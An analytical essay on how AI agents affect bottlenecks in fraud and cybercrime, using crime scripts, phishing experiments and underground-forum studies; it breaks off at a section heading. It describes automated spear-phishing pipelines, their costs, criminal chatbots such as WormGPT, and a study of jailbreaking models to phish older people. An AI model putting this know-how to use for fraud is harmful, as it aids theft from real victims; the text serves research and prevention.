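# AI agents and crime scripts: which steps of cyber and fraud operations are still bottlenecks

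## What a crime script is and what makes a step a bottleneck

A crime script describes an offence as an ordered series of steps, along with the people, resources and conditions that each step needs. Criminologists have written scripts for burglary, car theft and drug manufacturing, and more recently for online crimes such as phishing, ransomware and romance scams. AI agents are language models connected to tools, and they can plan and carry out a series of actions and react to the results. They can take over some of the work in a fraud or a break-in. Whether offenders then complete more crimes depends on which work the agents take over, because one step, the bottleneck, usually limits how many offences an operation can complete.

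### From the restaurant to the robbery

The idea began in research on how a computer might understand stories. In 1977, Roger Schank and Robert Abelson suggested that people store their knowledge of everyday procedures in something like a theatrical script. Their favourite example was the restaurant, where a customer enters, waits for a table, gets the menu, orders, eats, gets the bill, pays and leaves. Each event makes the next one possible. A script also has roles, props and a location, and it can have different versions, which Schank and Abelson called tracks. In the fast-food track, for example, customers don't wait to be seated.

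In 1994, the criminologist Derek Cornish applied the idea of a script to crime in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*. He wanted a tool for situational crime prevention, which tries to make offences harder, riskier or less rewarding rather than change the offender's character. Its practitioners often had only fragmentary information, so they concentrated on the moments they knew about, such as the choice of a target. Similarly, police dealing with professional car theft paid close attention to how thieves disguise stolen vehicles, since that helps detection, but less to information that might have prevented the theft. An analyst who has to fill in every stage of a script at least notices which stages lack information.

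Cornish proposed a "universal script" of nine scenes as a template for crime scripts. *Understanding eWhoring* (Hutchings and Pastrana, 2019), a study of a fraud that sells fake sexual encounters, lists them in order, from preparation to exit. The suburban burglary that Leclerc and Morgenthaler use as an illustration in *Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet through crime scripts* fits these scenes. The burglar picks up tips and finds a van (preparation), drives into a housing development (entry) and loiters without drawing attention (pre-condition). Next, the burglar scans the houses for signs of reward and risk (instrumental pre-condition), approaches one to see whether anyone is home (instrumental initiation), breaks in (instrumental actualization) and steals the goods (doing). Afterwards the burglar loads the van and keeps up a plausible reason for being there (post-condition),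 then leaves (exit). Selling the goods is a further script.

Cornish meant the scenes as places to intervene. Once the scenes are in order, an analyst can match each known preventive measure to the scene where it works and see which scenes have none. Cornish also listed the ways an attempt to steal a fast car for joyriding can fail without any intervention. Failure is a bigger part of offending than of dining out because a restaurant is set up to help the customer through the script, while a burglar or fraudster works in a hostile setting with other people, some of whom are unwilling or unaware of their role. Experienced offenders therefore develop scripts with many branches for foreseeable trouble, while beginners' scripts are less developed.

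### Why models of intrusion stop short of the money

Computer security has its own step-by-step models, which are better known than crime scripts. The most famous is the cyber kill chain, which Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of Lockheed Martin adapted from military targeting doctrine in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. It divides an intrusion into seven phases. The attacker researches a target (reconnaissance), builds a malicious file (weaponization), gets it to the victim (delivery), triggers it (exploitation), secures a lasting foothold (installation), opens a channel for remote control (command and control) and finally pursues the goal of the intrusion (actions on objectives). The three call it a chain because breaking any one link stops the attack, which is close to Cornish's reasoning.

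The difference is in the last phase. Hutchins and his co-authors had in mind well-funded groups of spies that spend years inside networks looking for economic or military secrets, so the last phase is typically copying the data. A thief who has copied the data still has to find somebody to pay for it and then keep the payment.

The other standard reference is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It sorts behaviour into tactics, the attacker's reasons for an action, and techniques, the ways of doing it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 14 tactics and 216 techniques for attacks on organisations' computer systems. In August 2023 MITRE added a single technique for stealing money, *Financial Theft* (2023), with no subdivisions. In May 2025 Sundar wrote in *Fight Fraud with Threat-Informed Defense* (2025) that nobody had yet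 made a comparably detailed catalogue for financial fraud.

MITRE released the Fight Fraud Framework (F3) in April 2026. *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3* (Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron, 2026) explains that it adds two tactics missing from ATT&CK. Positioning covers what a fraudster does after getting in to prepare the theft, such as gathering or altering data. Monetization covers turning the stolen asset into usable funds. The complaint that security models ignore the money therefore no longer holds for all of them. However, F3 is a catalogue of behaviour for defenders to recognise, and it isn't designed to record how many people or hours each behaviour takes, which is the information needed to identify a bottleneck.

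Five steps are enough to describe both an intrusion and a fraud: choose a target, obtain tools and accounts, break in or win trust, receive the money, and move it out of reach. These steps roughly match the two security models as follows.

| Step | Kill chain phase | F3 tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
| Obtain tools and accounts | Weaponization | Resource development |
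| Break in or win trust | Delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control | Initial access, positioning |
| Receive the money | Actions on objectives | Execution |
| Move it out of reach | None | Monetization |

The five steps don't always fit well. The scammer installs nothing on a computer when a romance scam victim sends money willingly, and F3's tactic of avoiding detection applies to all five steps. Cornish would also have objected that the script is too coarse. He warned against generalising too early, because prevention depends on details that vary even between kinds of car theft. A five-step script helps compare where operations get stuck, but it isn't detailed enough for designing a particular bank's controls.

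### Skill, time and reliability

Three constraints can make a step slow: skill (what offenders know how to do), time (how many hours the step takes), and reliability (how often it works without failure or exposure). Suppose a gang wants to defraud people in a country whose language its members speak badly. Skill is the limit if nobody can write a convincing letter. Time is the limit if one member can, but needs an hour for each. Reliability is the limit if the letters are fine but the phone call afterwards gives the caller away. These constraints have different remedies, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others or make them worse.

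A chatbot returns text, and a person still has to act on it. An AI agent can take actions itself. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how this works for agents that write software. Developers train a model to produce commands as well as prose ("read this file", "write that one"), a surrounding program detects the commands and carries them out, and the whole system runs in a loop. Agents for other work follow much the same pattern. A chatbot can supply missing skill and save some typing, but an agent can also take over hours of work because it continues to the next action by itself. It may not do so reliably, and the operator, the person who sets its goal and supervises it, has to deal with any errors. Checking an agent's work also takes time, so a step that looks automated may still be limited by how fast one person can check the results.

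### An example with invented numbers

Imagine a fraud operation with different people on each task. In a week it can research 40 cases, contact 400 people, hold conversations with 10 and pay out the proceeds of 25. Every completed fraud has to pass through all four tasks. The weekly output is then the smallest of the four numbers:

output = min(40, 400, 10, 25) = 10

Now give the operation better technology, one task at a time.

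| Change | Research | Contacts | Conversations | Payouts | Frauds completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 400 | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| Ten times the contacts | 40 | 4,000 | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| Twenty times the conversations | 40 | 400 | 200 | 25 | 25 |
| The same, with payouts raised to 100 | 40 | 400 | 200 | 100 | 40 |

Raising contacts does not change output. Raising conversations twentyfold, from 10 to 200, lifts output only two and a half times, to 25, because payouts become the bottleneck. If the gang then finds more ways to pay out, research becomes the limit at 40. This is why a large measured gain at one step, such as the number of scam messages sent, is weak evidence about how many people lose money.

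An agent's errors reduce its effective capacity. If it holds those 200 conversations but blunders in nine out of ten, so that the victim walks away, only 20 usable conversations remain. That is fewer than the 25 payouts available, so conversation is still the bottleneck despite the twentyfold increase in volume.

The rule of the smallest number assumes a division of labour, but a lone offender can spend time saved on one step on any of the others. Suppose one person works 40 hours a week and each fraud takes four hours, two and a half of them in conversation. That person can complete 10 frauds a week. If an agent cuts the conversation to half an hour, each fraud takes two hours and the person can complete 20. Savings on a step that is not the bottleneck therefore help small operations most, at least until they reach a limit that extra hours cannot raise, such as the number of bank accounts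 available to receive money.

### What the criminal market had already loosened

Long before AI agents, offenders got around most of their own limits by paying someone else. Cybercrime-as-a-service is the market in which they buy or rent tools, access and support instead of producing them. Hughes and colleagues trace its growth from the 1980s and early 1990s, when a small number of fairly skilled enthusiasts built their own tools. Larger communities followed, in which novices used other people's programs with little idea of how they worked. Those programs were hard to use, so people began selling help with configuring them, and sellers eventually found it more profitable to run the tools themselves and sell the results. From the 2000s on, groups specialised in separate steps, such as selling entry to compromised systems or renting out networks of hijacked computers. Some kinds of cybercrime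 rely on a few low-paid workers with almost no technical skill.

In *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues describe cybercrime as an industrialised economy with shared infrastructure. Lusthaus (2025) gives a similar picture in *The Cybercrime Industry*, based on seven years of fieldwork in 20 countries and interviews with almost 250 police officers, security professionals and former offenders. He found coders, managers, marketers and street criminals in distinct roles. He also notes that cash-out, which means turning stolen data, access or transfers into money the offender can keep, sometimes needs almost no technical ability.

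An AI agent that supplies technical skill competes with a market that already sells it, often cheaply. Cybercrime probably never took as much skill as the headlines suggested. Collier and Clayton (2022) observe in *A “sophisticated attack”?* that almost every cybercrime gets reported as sophisticated, and explain how incentives lead people to describe very ordinary events that way.

The market is weaker on reliability. Lusthaus asks how an industry grew up among anonymous people who have strong reasons to cheat one another, cannot go to court and cannot threaten violence online. Forums fill part of the gap with reputations and their own enforcement, but a gang that buys in a step still has to trust a stranger to do it. An agent that could do the same work would remove that need, which may matter more than any skill the agent brings.

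The market did not eliminate tedious work either. According to Hughes and colleagues, one barrier that has kept many criminal businesses small is the difficulty of automating administration, customer management and cash-out while police and service providers try to disrupt them. These jobs require patience more than brilliance, and in theory they suit an AI agent well.

### How a criminal business grows

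A crime script describes one offence. It does not explain why some kinds of cybercrime become industries and others die out. The most useful account of that difference treats offenders as start-up founders. In *Silicon den*, Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021) built this account from a series of case studies, and Hughes and colleagues set it out as a six-stage curve.

1. Preconditions: the infrastructure that has to exist before a crime of this type can start.
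2. Barriers to entry, such as a skill or a resource that newcomers lack.
3. Pathways to scale, the routes from a first success to a business, which rival offenders compete to find.
4. Bottlenecks that hold back that growth.
5. Defenders, who at this point are absent or ineffective.
6. Saturation, where competition for resources sets a hard limit.

Unlike a legal start-up, the team write in their summary of the paper on the research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, a malware gang cannot raise venture capital or sell shares, so it has to pay for new products out of its profits. They compare this to running a technology company with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". An AI agent that is cheap to try therefore suits a gang better than one that needs months of expensive adaptation.

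The growth model also accounts for defenders who respond to each gain and competitors who want the same things. The throughput example leaves them out, so with invented numbers its output can keep climbing as one capacity after another rises. If every gang uses AI agents to hold conversations, the gangs still compete for accounts to receive the money and for people willing to answer a stranger. A lower barrier to entry can even reduce each offender's takings by bringing in more offenders.

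### What the scripts of online fraud have in common

The best survey of existing fraud scripts is Leclerc and Morgenthaler's, for the Australian Institute of Criminology. They started with 3,251 records, read 178 in full and ended with 19 studies, covering crimes including phishing by email and text message, ransomware, stolen card data, phone scams, romance scams and investment fraud. Three elements recur across these crimes.

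One bottleneck is communication with the victim. In most cases the offenders deal with the victim directly at some point, posing as a bank employee on the phone or a chief executive in an email to the finance department, or appearing as themselves on a ransomware gang's payment site. Another is the recruitment of enablers, people outside the core group who make the crime possible. Some are professionals, such as malware developers, and others are insiders at a bank or post office who help for a small fee. Leclerc and Morgenthaler think many of these crimes would be unlikely without enablers. The third is the use of money mules, whose accounts receive and pass on criminal proceeds. The supply of mules may be a tighter limit than anything technical.

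All three depend on people rather than on feats of hacking, and they differ in how far software might replace those people. A language model can hold a conversation. It might replace some enablers, such as a caller or a programmer, but is unlikely to replace an insider with access to customers' records. A mule is useful because the account belongs to a real person other than the thief, and an agent can't provide that through skill alone.

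The reliability of these findings depends on how the scripts were made, and the method has real weaknesses. Many of the 19 studies cover too few stages for anyone to reconstruct the whole offence. Very few propose preventive measures, although prevention was Cornish's reason for writing scripts. The concept itself is also loose. In *Rewriting the Script*, Ekblom and Gill (2015) call its foundation in cognitive science unclear and too narrow for how criminologists now use it.

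Researchers also build scripts from different materials and by different rules. Hutchings and Pastrana worked from 6,519 forum posts in 297 threads offering tutorials, and one of them did all the coding, using a written codebook to keep the categories consistent. A second coder might still have divided the steps differently, and a tutorial records what offenders advise, which may differ from what they do. Police files, by contrast, may cover only part of an operation. Rossy and Ribaux (2020), in *Orienting the Development of Crime Analysis Processes in Police Organisations*, show how a single impostor scam can involve hacking, identity theft, the fraud itself and money laundering, each by people with only weak ties to the others. An officer who sees one of those offences has little chance of reconstructing the chain.

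Some of this can be fixed. Criminologists have proposed checklists for judging scripts, with criteria such as completeness, consistency and whether each step can be traced to evidence. Leclerc and Morgenthaler recommend rebuilding the script of the same fraud from several kinds of data, updating it as methods change and, where possible, talking to offenders. Updating is the most urgent of these. They ran their main search in late 2021 and added only two later studies, so nearly all the scripts they reviewed describe fraud as people practised it before ChatGPT.

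## Choosing targets and writing the first message

In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier and asks an organisation to make a payment. The request may be only a few lines long, but before sending it the fraudster has to find an organisation, someone there who can release money, someone whose instructions that person would follow, and a plausible reason for the payment. This research takes about as long for a victim who can lose $500 as for one who can lose $500,000, so fraudsters mostly spent their time on large companies.

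### One sports club

Cisco's security research group, Talos, argues that AI has changed this. Its example is an attempted fraud against a small community sports club that one of its researchers belongs to. An email in the chair's name asked the treasurer to make a bank transfer. The treasurer replied asking for the recipient's details and promptly received them. The names were right and the sum fitted the club's usual spending, but the reason given was vague and the tone slightly off. The treasurer phoned the chair, who knew nothing about the request.

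In August 2026 Talos described this kind of fraud as a crime script of seven steps. In the first four, the fraudster prepares by identifying the victim, the person to impersonate and the pretext. The fraudster then tailors the message (step five) and delivers it (step six), and the victim reacts (step seven). Talos thinks AI can automate the first five steps, which leaves delivery and the victim's reaction. It considers delivery the best place to interrupt the script. It expects fraudsters to move from a few large frauds to many small ones, since small sums from many victims can add up to as much. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) makes the same forecast for small and medium-sized firms.

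This is an analyst's argument from one incident, and Talos offers no evidence that the fraudster used AI. Small organisations had this problem before chatbots could write a decent email. In March 2021, the treasurer of a German club got a request in the chairwoman's name to send €8,139.60 to Italy, and uncovered the fraud with a phone call, according to Mimikama's *Fraudsters manipulate employees of companies or clubs!*. The Charity Commission for England and Wales warned about the same fraud in its 2018 *Alert for charities*, after a series of cases in which fraudsters posed as head teachers. The Cricketer's *Cricket clubs warned about fraud attempts* describes fake chairmen writing to treasurers around the UK.

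AI saves fraudsters little research when one web page lists an organisation's chair and treasurer. In *Bridge Fraud URGENT*, the English Bridge Union presumes that fraudsters took officers' names from club websites. The Swiss NCSC's *Churches, schools, associations and political parties increasingly the victims of CEO scams* (2024) gives the same explanation for scams reported by churches, schools and political parties.

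### What cheaper research does to the choice of victim

An approach to one target pays for itself when

chance of payment × sum paid > cost of the approach

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, estimated the cost of spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to its recipient. The team researched four people by hand and wrote each an email, which took about 34 minutes per person, including 23 minutes of research. Their automated tool did the same work for about four cents. They valued a fraudster's time at either the average American wage of $34.55 an hour or a Russian one of $5.47. Nobody knows how likely a target is to pay, so suppose that one approach in 500 succeeds.

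| Who does the work | Cost per target | Smallest payment that covers the cost |
|---|---|---|
| A person at the American wage | $19.58 | $9,790 |
| A person at the Russian wage | $3.10 | $1,550 |
| The automated tool | $0.04 | $20 |

At these odds, a fraudster whose time is worth little could already profit by targeting a club treasurer who can send €8,000, which fits the cases from before AI.

A fraudster's hours are limited, however, so they can't approach every profitable target. At 34 minutes each, one person can approach about 70 targets in a 40-hour week. Approaching only companies that would pay $50,000 if the fraud worked brings in an average of $7,000 a week, compared with $700 for clubs that would pay $5,000. The fraudster therefore skips the clubs, even though approaching them would be profitable. Once the research takes nobody's time, the fraudster can write to both.

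Heiding and colleagues still needed about a minute to check each automated email, even when they changed nothing. At that rate one person can check 2,400 a week, which at the same odds would bring in roughly five payments, each of which needs an account to receive it. The team estimated that building the tool took 260 hours, or about $16,000. They calculated that a fraudster at the lower wage would have to target about 10,000 people to break even, or 54,000 if few clicks led to payments.

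The sums that fraudsters request are only a rough check on whether they have moved towards smaller victims. According to *Business email compromise attacks surged dangerously in April* (2026), by the security company Fortra, 14% of the wire transfers requested that month were for less than $10,000 and 73% were for between $10,000 and $50,000. In August the average was $51,453. But wire transfers made up only 16.2% of the attacks Fortra counted in August, while 47.4% asked for gift cards, and the Swiss NCSC puts a typical gift-card request at several hundred francs. Small requests are therefore common, but these figures don't link them to the use of AI to research victims.

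Tailored openings don't seem to dominate either. Microsoft counted about 10.7 million business email compromise attacks in the first quarter of 2026 and attributed most of them to low-effort, generic messages. In the Swiss reports, the first email says only that the boss has an urgent job and can't talk on the phone, and the specific request follows if somebody answers. This may be why generic messages work, since the fraudster needs little research on the many people who never reply. Sending in bulk is therefore an older way around the same bottleneck.

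AI may be writing many of those generic emails. Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds* reports that Hoxhunt, which sells phishing training, classed fewer than 5% of the attacks it saw for most of 2025 as AI-generated, then 56% in December. These figures depend on how well Hoxhunt can recognise AI writing, and an AI-written email isn't necessarily tailored to its recipient.

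### What happened when researchers sent the emails

Heiding and colleagues also tested their tool on people in 2024, using models that are now several generations old. They recruited 101 people through university flyers and mailing lists, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups.

| Email | Clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
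| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI alone | 54% |
| The same, with a person free to correct it | 56% |

The tool's research was accurate and useful for 88% of the people. For another 8% it found the right person but little useful information, and for 4% it described the wrong person. The models never refused to do the research, so the most familiar deliberate safeguard did not slow this step.

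The data from Heiding and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that AI now performed on par with human experts. With about 25 people in each group, the standard error on the three higher click rates is around 12 percentage points, so the AI could have done much better or much worse than the experts. The experts had written one email for their whole group, an invitation to join interdisciplinary research, while the tool wrote a separate email for each person. The participants had also given their university and field when they signed up, which helped the tool find the right person. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), has the same click rates.

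*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) has since made the missing comparison in a much larger test, run during regular phishing training at a German university with 7,741 staff. Given only an email address, the study's software searched the web, used language models to condense the results into a profile, and wrote an email based on it. Of the people who received these emails, 10.0% clicked, compared with 3.7% for a generic email written by AI and 4.1% for a generic email written by people. A senior researcher with phishing experience also wrote individual emails to 100 staff, with five minutes to research each person and two to write, and 24.2% of them clicked.

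When people also tailored each email individually, their emails were more than twice as effective as the machine's. Czybik and colleagues used fairly small models on their own hardware, and ChatGPT produced better profiles in a side trial, so stronger models would probably narrow the gap. The researchers also warned staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered every rate.

The paper's headline result, that AI tailoring nearly tripled the click rate, overstates the effect. Only staff with some public information about them could get a tailored email, while most of those who got the generic emails had none. The team also sent each generic email to 300 staff who did have public information, and they clicked more often, about 7% of the time for the AI version and 5% for the human one. Compared with this fairer baseline, tailoring raised the click rate by a factor of 1.5 to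 2.

More information about a person did not make the emails better. Staff with the longest profiles clicked 6.3% of the time, against more than 12% for everyone else who got a tailored email. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had a lot of material, they paraphrased more and drifted away from the concrete facts. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers AI-written phishing emails with four levels of workplace detail, from the employer's name up to a colleague and a shared project. Each added level raised the odds that a worker would choose to open the link by 28%, but wrong or ill-fitting details made people suspicious. The workers knew that every email was fake, so the study measured their judgements, not real clicks.

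A widely reported Hoxhunt result suggests instead that AI has overtaken human experts at phishing. SecurityWeek's *AI Now Outsmarts Humans in Spear Phishing, Analysis Shows* presents it as a 55% improvement in AI's performance since 2023. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) gives the underlying click rates. The rate for AI emails was 2.9% in March 2023, 2.1% in November 2024 and 2.78% in March 2025. Over the same period, the rate for emails by human experts fell from 4.2% to 2.3% to 2.25%. AI took the lead because people clicked less on the human emails, while its own rate ended slightly below where it started.

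### Better wording or cheaper research

AI could help a fraudster at this step by writing a more persuasive email or by making a tailored one cheaper. The evidence that AI writes more persuasive emails is thin. In the German test, the generic AI email did no better than the generic human one. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), a study of roughly 9,000 employees at one educational organisation, found that AI-written emails that seemed to come from inside the organisation were as effective as human-written ones, and in some cases more so. But the human-written emails in these comparisons all came from people who write well. A gang that writes its victims' language badly has more to gain from a fluent model, and none of these tests measured that gain.

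The evidence that automation makes research cheaper is much stronger. Czybik and colleagues' software took about 45 seconds and cost less than three cents per email, while the researcher took seven minutes. In the 11 hours and 40 minutes the researcher spent on 100 emails, the software could have written more than 900. Even at its lower click rate, those would bring about 93 clicks, compared with the researcher's 24. In *Social-HUMINT* (2026), an automated pipeline profiled 14 participants from their social media, taking about eight and a half minutes and costing 14 to 18 cents for each. That is slower and more expensive than Czybik and colleagues' software, but the cost is still trivial for a fraudster.

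Whether the extra seven minutes are worthwhile depends on how much the victim would lose. Suppose one click in 50 leads to a payment. For a victim who would lose $50,000, the researcher's email is worth $242 on average and the automated one $100, so seven minutes of work earn an extra $142. For a victim who would lose $500, they earn an extra $1.42, and the software could have written to nine other people in the meantime. A large company is therefore still worth a person's attention, and automated research matters most for victims who would lose too little to justify seven minutes of work.

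These studies measured research on individuals, but business email compromise depends on relationships, including who approves payments and whose request would seem normal. Some of this information is never published online. Czybik and colleagues found no public information for 48% of the university's staff. However, a fraudster may not need much detail. *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a student thesis from Utrecht, describes a simulated campaign in a professional services firm in which emails tailored to the organisation led more people to complete the requested action than emails tailored to the individual. Both did better than generic emails from the firm's earlier campaigns, but there was no control group at the time.

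### A click is not a payment

The Utrecht thesis is unusual in counting what happens after the click. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a phishing click leads to money, so they used a marketing figure, the median 2.35% of clicks on legitimate offers that lead to a sale. Their profit figures depend heavily on this rate. At American wages, fully automated phishing earns $66 an hour with the median rate, loses $11 an hour with the lowest rate they tried (0.6%), and earns $310 an hour with the highest (7.9%). They expect these profit figures to be too high because they left out the time it takes to turn a click into revenue.

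Business email compromise may not involve a link. The fraudster needs a reply, and then has to keep up the pretence until the victim transfers the money. The treasurer of the sports club replied and even asked where to send the money, which would have counted as a success in a test that measured replies.

Older people lose large amounts of money to online fraud, but here too researchers have measured only the first response. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 of them (11%) clicked on a link. The study had no comparison group that received human-written emails. One of the 12, an 85-year-old retired physician, said in an interview that he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

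## Obtaining tools, accounts and infrastructure

After picking a victim, a fraudster needs an account to write from, and often a fake website or phone number. An intruder needs attack software and a server to run it from. Offenders who couldn't make these things were buying or renting them before AI agents arrived, so technical skill may no longer have been the bottleneck at this step. In that case, an agent that writes good code speeds up work that was delaying few offenders.

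The most thorough test of this is by Hughes and colleagues, who searched underground forums for offenders' conversations about AI. They published their findings in March 2026 and have since extended the study to July.

### What the researchers read

The researchers used CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, going back over 15 years. Some of the forums are general, and others cover subjects such as game cheating, romance scams or passive income. The researchers searched for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" and kept whole threads to preserve the context of replies. They dropped everything from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. That left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025.

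There were too many to read closely, so they drew three samples. Two were random samples of 300 threads each, one spread across forums and months and the other across topics that a statistical model had found. For the third, they used a language model to pick out 2,603 threads about coding with AI. Two researchers analysed all three samples, and one also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

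The third sample alone would have misled the team. About a fifth of its threads were off-topic, and the rest were long, detailed conversations about coding, which made coding look like forum members' main use of AI. The random samples showed other, far more common uses that the team hadn't known to ask the model for.

The extended study covers 175,290 threads up to 10 July 2026, and the team read 575 of them for the new period. The total nearly doubled in seven months, but it is a poor measure of criminal interest because the search words included "model" and "prompt", which also match many threads unrelated to AI. In the original data, none of the 11 topics that were clearly about AI drew more than 100 threads in any month. These counts are probably too low, because the statistical model did not assign 44% of the threads from one forum's AI boards to any topic.

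### Criminal chatbots

Since 2023, sellers have advertised chatbots made for crime, such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. They promised models without safeguards, often trained on hacking material. If beginners were held back by a lack of technical skill, these products should have helped them start committing cybercrime.

Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that they did. Most of the discussion was requests for free access and speculation about the future of hacking, and people who tried the tools said they couldn't produce usable code without expert help. One much-publicised product soon left the market, and people claiming to be its developers wrote that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Talk about such products has declined since early 2024.

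Open forums might not attract the more experienced criminals. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, also covered forums that admit members only by invitation or after vetting. Working with Flare Systems, a company that monitors criminal forums, they analysed 163 threads from 21 forums between January and July 2025. Members mentioned 27 criminal AI products, but 21 of them came up only once or twice, and experienced members dismissed several as scams or renamed ordinary chatbots. Maras, in *AI crime*, an article for the UN crime research institute UNICRI, describes a newer type of product that supposedly runs on its developer's own model and private servers. Her example, Xanthorox, is one of the 21 products that forum members mentioned only once or twice.

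The security company ReliaQuest says the underground market's AI products are weak because building an effective offensive tool is expensive and difficult, and the result is still unreliable. The market therefore mostly sells access to existing models.

Beginners also had a better alternative in the working scripts that circulate on the forums, which their makers often give away once the scripts have lost some of their effect. A beginner can run one without understanding it, whereas code from a chatbot may contain mistakes that only a programmer would notice. Hughes and colleagues add that newcomers join forums partly for company and a sense of belonging, which a chatbot tutor doesn't provide.

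### Skilled users save time

People who could already program got more out of AI. One forum member spent an hour trying ten scripts for a routine email job before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. The tools mostly replaced looking up error messages and copying code from websites, and most of the success stories were about members' legitimate jobs and hobbies. Members who used AI on larger projects said they had to know enough to find its mistakes, and some worried that they were losing their own skills. Hughes and colleagues saw no credible account of a forum member using AI to find a new vulnerability, although AI companies have documented intrusions run with agents.

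The tools caught on in January 2026, when many forum members began using Anthropic's model Claude for ordinary programming, at about the same time as the software industry did. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and there were many more complaints about AI-written projects that had become hard to maintain.

The skilled users' gains didn't last either. Many members reported that prices for software work were dropping and freelance jobs were drying up. It became typical for members to finish a program with AI's help and then complain that they couldn't make money from it. Writing the software was no longer the slow part for them, and finding customers now limited what they earned.

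Since mid-2025, forum members have worried increasingly about losing their day jobs in programming to AI. Hughes and colleagues suggest that layoffs could push skilled developers towards fraud, and that this could affect cybercrime more than the AI tools do directly.

### Adoption in crowded markets

AI was adopted most in businesses that earn very little per victim or visitor and had therefore automated long before. One such business fills websites with text to draw visitors from search engines and earn advertising money. From 2024, people doing this complained that it paid less and less, and partly blamed Google for answering searches with its own AI summaries. They responded by using language models to produce more pages, which adds to the glut of such pages. They still had to edit the text to keep search engines from ranking it lower. Other schemes, such as selling AI-written e-books,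 often made only a few hundred dollars a week.

Language models helped social media bots more clearly. Platforms find fake accounts partly by looking for repeated patterns, and the models make the accounts' text and behaviour more varied. The University of Edinburgh, where Collier works, lists hiding these patterns among the most successful uses in the study, along with running bots that harass women and make money from fraud.

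Romance fraud is the most instructive case because its operators had used stock videos and prepared messages for years. Hughes and colleagues studied them and people in the related trade of selling fake sexual encounters. Some tried to use AI to talk to more people at once, others used generated images and cloned voices to make a small number of conversations more convincing, and the rest used it for background work such as setting up fake profiles. The results were mixed. One forum member said that bots that answered messages on their own gave themselves away when asked a complicated question. Another, discussing AI-generated influencers, bet that 4,995 of every 5,000 members who copied the scheme would fail.

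There also seemed to be fewer potential victims. Members thought that many people who might once have fallen for a romance scam were now turning to chatbots for companionship, and that the rest had become more suspicious of anything automated. They also faced competition from agencies that manage performers on OnlyFans, a subscription site for adult content. Some concluded that human attention had become more valuable, and the team saw a shift towards fewer, more personal deceptions at a higher price. This is the saturation stage of the growth model described earlier.

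### How much silence on a forum proves

Up to the end of 2025, Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of using agents for administrative work, which should suit them, and found nobody selling such a service. Some discussion appeared in 2026, mostly about routine maintenance and running bots.

They argue that this silence suggests agents have not transformed the business, since otherwise someone should be selling the method. Earlier tools quickly led to a trade in add-ons and guides, and anyone who could demonstrate a working method would gain status and customers.

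Two of their observations weaken this argument. When members asked for simple bots to do jobs on web marketplaces, others generally told them to use the mainstream companies' agents, and there is little point in selling what anyone can get from OpenAI or Anthropic. The team also saw discussion of AI article-writing fall steadily after an early peak, and took this as a sign that the methods had started to work. Members may therefore say little about a method because it works or because it fails, and the difference is whether they discussed it heavily first. For agents, the period of heavy discussion may have begun in 2026, when members started to request and advertise "skills", packaged instructions that prepare an agent for a particular job.

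Studies of open forums also miss people who are unwilling to talk in public. Hughes and colleagues couldn't see closed groups or larger organisations, and some communities may have moved to Telegram and Discord. Dupont and colleagues had access to more selective forums and still judged that criminal use of AI was at the stage of "experimental curiosity" in the first half of 2025. However, they warn that members may keep their most valuable knowledge to themselves, and that some supposed offenders are undercover security analysts. They also found more ambition than Hughes and colleagues did. Programmers offered custom systems, including automated callers for fraud, and one elite forum opened an AI section in March 2025 at its members' request.

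In a third study, *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) compared nine communities on Dread, a large English-language darknet forum, from February 2018 to January 2026. They grouped the communities by the stage of fraud each deals with and counted posts and comments that used any of 32 AI terms.

| What the communities discuss | Posts and comments | Mentions of AI | Share |
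|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Stolen card data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fraud methods | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| False identity documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Fraud against banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Laundering | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

AI came up more than 20 times as often in discussions of hacking tools as in those about banks or laundering. It was first mentioned in the discussions about banks in May 2024 and in those about laundering in February 2025. The counts are probably too low throughout, because most of the search terms were product names and a post that only said "AI" wasn't counted. Sundriyal and colleagues can't tell whether the gap reflects a real limit, a delay, or the way people in these trades discuss their work.

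### Two imagined futures

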